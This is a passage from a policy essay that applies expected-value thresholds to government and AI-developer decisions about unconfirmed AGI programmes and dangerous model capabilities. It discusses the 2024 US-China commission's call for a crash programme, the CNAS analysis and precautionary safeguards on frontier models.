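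A rival's reaction can be the largest harm. In the earlier case, F was 1, M was 19 and the threshold was 5 per cent. If acting on a programme that doesn't exist also has a 30 per cent chance of starting an arms race that does 20 units of harm, F rises to 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 7, and the threshold rises to 7/26, about 27 per cent. The government should now hold back after either search, although the evidence about the programme hasn't changed. Even a 10 per cent chance would raise the threshold to about 14 per cent.

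Rivals react to what they believe, which may be false. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on this kind of danger. In one of them, Karl Mueller argues that a country might attack a rival's AGI project because it feared a disarming strike, even if AGI could never make such a strike possible. Miles Brundage warns that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty about who has what is more dangerous than speed, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on openness, but a government that suspects its rival of hiding a programme has a reason to hide its own.

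Some advocates of precaution reply that the first country to get AGI will dominate the world permanently, so M is practically unlimited and almost any probability justifies acting. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts this, arguing that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them, so even a much richer country could not safely invade a nuclear power. Even an enormous M would not settle the matter, because if both sides believed that AGI meant permanent supremacy, each would have a strong reason to attack the other's project, and F could then include a nuclear war.

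### The 2024 call for a crash programme

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment its highest priority rating for defence orders. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, and one of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

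The commission's evidence was mostly about China's broader ambitions. The chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), described China's public plans to lead in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and to depend less on foreign suppliers. It also noted that a national project had given China the atomic bomb in 1964. China's results in AI were mixed, and the commission found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and, with its partners, had the advantage in advanced chips.

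For *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely read the full report of almost 800 pages. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending the project, and no evidence for Helberg's claim. He also noted that the commission defines AGI as both matching people and surpassing the best of them at every task, which makes it unclear when the project would have succeeded.

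A reader called Seth objected that Lovely had cited little evidence himself, and that China's 2017 plan was a poor guide to what its leaders privately wanted by then. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was convincing evidence against one. That is too strong, because the commissioners had received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so the public report might have contained no evidence even if they had some. But the public report gives Congress no reason to think there was a race, and Lovely was right to say so.

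Seth also thought China was probably not racing yet but might start in response to an American push. If so, the commission's proposal could help make Helberg's claim true.

An American AGI might be worth having whatever China does, and the commission presented leadership in AGI as a goal in its own right, so the proposal does not depend entirely on China racing to build AGI. But on that argument, its supporters have to show what a government project would add to what companies are already doing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the same commission, cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI-related capital in 2025. The same source put the figure for China's main cloud providers at less than $40 billion, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. xAI used about 33 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.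 Because American companies are already this far ahead in spending, going without a government project would lose less than having no American AGI effort at all.

Luong describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, open models through factories and the rest of the economy, where their use produces data for better models. She leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it lacks chips. If she is right about the strategy, a crash programme would target the wrong kind of competition. She also notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed sharply in 2025, so an American lead is no reason to ignore Chinese progress.

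The commission was still asking for the project in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of its members. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared that November. UA.News' *US Commission*, relaying a CNBC story, says the commission found that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's best chips and that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of American export controls. This suggests that the controls, a cheaper response, were already delaying China, so a crash programme could add even less.

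Suppose, for illustration, that a mistaken crash programme would cause a loss of 10 and a justified one would avoid a loss of 15. Starting the programme then makes sense only if the chance that it is justified is above 40 per cent. China's wish to lead in technology is well documented, but it falls far short of establishing a 40 per cent chance of a state-led race to AGI.

### Planning for AGI without forecasting it

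CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how this would affect competition between the United States and China. This helps a reader estimate M, but the paper doesn't forecast whether or when AGI will arrive, so its assumption can't be used to estimate p.

CNAS concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and may never be, the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. It also concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into economic growth, influence or military power, and might find that other tools achieved the same ends with fewer resources. The first conclusion lowers the probability of a Chinese race and the second lowers M, so both weaken the case for a crash programme.

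Most of its recommendations are much cheaper than a Manhattan Project. It recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and discuss AGI with China and allies. It also recommends an exercise for officials to work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

An exercise costs little, and officials who have thought about intervention in advance are less likely to improvise in a crisis. The main risk is that Beijing hears of the exercise and mistakes it for a plan to intervene. CNAS's proposed talks could reduce that risk, and the prospects for them improved after the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026. The arrival of AGI may also be gradual and hard to observe, so an exercise that begins with officials learning that China has AGI would leave out the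 uncertainty they are most likely to face.

### When developers cannot rule a capability out

AI companies also act on capabilities they have not confirmed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not clearly rule out the need, as it had for earlier models. In February 2026 OpenAI also took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability.

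OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

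Saying that one "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability in Astra is stronger evidence than saying the same about a secret foreign programme. Nobody can ever rule out a hidden data centre somewhere in China, whatever the evidence. But OpenAI could test Astra directly, and companies had been able to rule out such capabilities in weaker models. When tests that usually rule out a dangerous capability fail to do so, the probability that the model has it should rise.

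The controls were also a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of some internal work and could then have lifted the controls. If someone had stolen a Critical model before the controls were in place, OpenAI could not have got it back. Suppose the delay did 1 unit of harm and the controls would prevent 49 units if Astra was Critical. A chance of just over 2 per cent that it was Critical would then have justified them. This reasoning does not apply to a national crash programme, which costs far more and may provoke a rival.

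Most of the risk falls on people outside the company that decides whether to take a precaution. Suppose a delay costs the company 1 in lost sales and, if the model is dangerous, prevents damage of 20, of which only 2 would fall on the company. The delay is worthwhile for society once the probability of danger reaches 5 per cent, but a company counting only its own losses will wait until it reaches 50 per cent. A company may also benefit from announcing that its model might be dangerously capable, since customers could take the warning as a sign of quality. OpenAI's designation is therefore stronger evidence when outsiders have also tested the model.

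In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to companies setting such thresholds at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr defined a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act, and thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks while society decides how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision, and that talk of an arms race with China is being used to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. They are right that measuring a risk gives no one the authority to accept it for others. Their criticism applies less well to the decisions about Opus 4 and Astra, where the developers tightened their controls before they had proof.

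A mistaken belief about another country's AI programme can make AI more dangerous at home. If officials think China is about to reach AGI, each month spent on safety testing seems a bigger disadvantage, so they will demand stronger evidence of danger before they delay a model.

### Cheaper and more reversible responses first

A government usually has options between doing nothing and starting an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It can compare them and begin with those it would regret least if the suspected programme turns out not to exist.

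Gathering more information usually comes first, but it is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the initial probability of a programme is 30 per cent, F is 1 and M is 4. Acting at once gains 0.5 on average. If a search would find 80 per cent of programmes and raise no false alarms, the government could wait for the result and act only if the search found a programme. It would then act 24 per cent of the time and gain 4 each time, for an average of 0.96. The search is therefore worth up to 0.46, almost half the loss from a mistaken response, provided the delay does no harm.

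A search that finds only 20 per cent of programmes could not change this decision. If it found nothing, the probability would still be 26 per cent, above the threshold of 20, so the government would act anyway. If M were 19, even the better search could not change the decision, because the government would also act at 8 per cent. Officials who ask for more intelligence should therefore be able to say what result would change their minds.

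The table gives illustrative values for other responses, in the same units. The exact figures matter less than how far apart the thresholds are.

| Response | F | M | Threshold | How easily a government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and rehearse a response | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4% | Easily, if it stays confidential |
| Fix software flaws and guard AI models against theft | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% | Easily, though there is seldom a reason to |
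| Tighten controls on chip exports | 2 | 8 | 20% | Partly, since the rival may have begun making its own chips |
| Start an AGI crash programme | 10 | 15 | 40% | With difficulty |
| Sabotage or attack the suspected site | 60 | 20 | 75% | Not at all |

If there is an 8 per cent chance that the programme exists, the government should make plans and strengthen its defences. At 26 per cent, it should also tighten export controls. Neither probability justifies a crash programme, let alone an attack. A low probability is enough to justify stronger defences partly because they also protect against other attackers, so little of the money is wasted if this programme doesn't exist.

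Defensive measures can still alarm a rival. Mueller lists concealment among the ways to protect AGI facilities from attack, but it also makes them harder for a rival to assess, and the rival's analysts may then assume the worst. Better locks and stronger network security protect a laboratory without hiding what it is.

The government can adjust its response as evidence arrives. Webster recommends preparing for a long competition while keeping the ability to speed up, because such a policy can be expanded or cut back. He suspects that China may be planning an AGI data centre at Beijing Military City, but he does not treat that suspicion as a reason for an all-out race. He suggests that the United States could lay the groundwork for its own very large AGI campus, which would shorten the delay if such a race became necessary.

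Such preparations can be undone only if someone is willing to undo them. The Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up both outlasted the fears that had started them. A government that begins a large response on uncertain evidence should therefore set a date when funding ends unless officials justify it again, using what they have learned since.
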